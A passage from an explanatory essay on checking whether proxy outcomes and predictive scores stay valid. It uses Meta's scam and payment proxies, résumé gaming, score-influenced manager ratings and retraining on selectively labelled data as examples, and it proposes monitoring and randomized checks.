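3. *Estimate.* Does an average or treatment effect calculated from the proxy lead to the same conclusion as one calculated from the real outcome?
4. *Domain.* Does the relation hold across experiments, places or periods?

A strong correlation at the second level doesn't guarantee success at the third. Suppose people who click on more adverts also buy more, and a new layout doubles everyone's clicks by causing accidental ones. Clicks and purchases are still strongly correlated among users of either layout, but the rise in clicks isn't evidence that sales rose. The proxy's errors are related to the treatment, so they don't cancel out when the layouts are compared.

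The correlation may also come from an unrepresentative sample. To estimate how common scams were on a messaging platform, Meta used expert reviews of about 42,000 accounts, mostly from a queue that over-represented suspicious ones. Experts judged 31.9% of these accounts to be scams. After weighting the sample to resemble the platform, the estimate was 3.0%. One of three candidate proxies had agreed strongly with the experts in the unweighted sample, but after weighting, the three detected only 17% to 32% of scams.

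A standard correction for bias in the proxy gave an estimate of 10.7%, more than three times the weighted estimate of 3.0%, because it treated the reviewed accounts as representative. The weighted estimate is also uncertain, since it depends heavily on a few accounts with very large weights. Meta rejected all three candidates and began developing a combination of several signals.

Meta rejected every candidate in two of the six applications that Darmon and colleagues describe. One was scams, and the other was advert quality, where the checks stopped the company from deploying a personalisation model trained on biased outcomes.

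A model can also predict individual outcomes imprecisely but still be informative about the effects of a change, as Meta found with late payments, which take more than 60 days to appear. Across 27 comparisons from 22 experiments, the effect calculated from the model's predictions had the same direction as the real effect in 23, and differences in the calculated effects explained 82% of the variation in the real ones. Extra heartbeats, by contrast, were informative about patients but misleading about drugs. Meta now uses the payment model to judge whether a change helps or harms, but not by how much.

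These are a company's accounts of its own software. The company altered the figures to protect confidential data but says it preserved their relative sizes. The checks also compare a proxy with an outcome already accepted as the real one, so if the experts are wrong about what counts as a scam, a proxy that agrees with them will pass. Darmon and colleagues state that the software establishes statistical agreement and not a causal mechanism.

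### After people start using the score

Even a well-designed validity test describes conditions before anyone used the score. The injury checks on Allegheny County's screening tool, for example, used calls from before the tool existed. Once an organisation acts on a score, the people being scored and the staff who see the score may behave differently.

Applicants may learn what raises the score. Suppose 20 of every 100 applicants to the chain mention "customer focus" on their résumés, and 70% of them would meet their sales target, compared with 40% of the others. A careers website then recommends the phrase, and another 40 applicants add it without becoming any better at selling. Now 60 applicants use the phrase, and 30 of them (14 + 16), or 50%, would meet the target. The gap between applicants who use the phrase and those who don't has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 10.

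Managers who can see the scores may also respond to them, giving high scorers better ratings or the best shifts. The model will then appear to predict ratings more accurately, even though its scores contain no more information about anyone's work.

Retraining on recent data, the obvious remedy for changes like these, can backfire when labels are selective. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies models whose use changes the data they later learn from. It shows that a model repeatedly retrained only on accepted people can end up arbitrarily far from the solution that would be stable if everyone's outcome were visible. In its example, the first model accepts only one type of person, all of whom turn out well. Each round of retraining makes the model more confident about that type, and the data include no rejected people whose outcomes could correct it.

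The chain would notice some of this if it kept comparing the score with several outcomes each year.

| Score's relation to ratings | Score's relation to sales | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged or stronger | Weaker | Managers see the score and rate accordingly |
| Weaker | Unchanged | Managers have changed what they reward |
| Weaker | Weaker | Applicants have adapted; the chain now hires from a narrower range of scores; coaching has helped the low scorers |
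| Unchanged | Unchanged | Nothing has changed, or two changes have cancelled out |

An organisation that tracked only ratings would miss the first pattern or mistake it for good news. But monitoring alone cannot explain the weaker relation in the third row, which could mean either that the score has deteriorated or that the coaching works. These two explanations call for opposite responses.

To tell them apart, the chain needs some people whom the score didn't affect. It could hire 200 applicants at random, hide their scores from managers and give them all the same coaching. If half of them met their targets, the margin of error around an AUC of 0.70 would be about ±0.07, small enough to notice a serious decline. The chain would also have outcomes for people it normally rejects.

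A child-welfare agency could investigate a random sample of low-scoring calls, though it can't ignore high-risk calls at random. A clinic that assigns nurses to patients above a strict cut-off score could compare patients just above it with patients just below. If 14% of those just below have an emergency, compared with 4% of those just above, the nurses are probably preventing emergencies, so the low rate among high scorers isn't a reason to drop the score.
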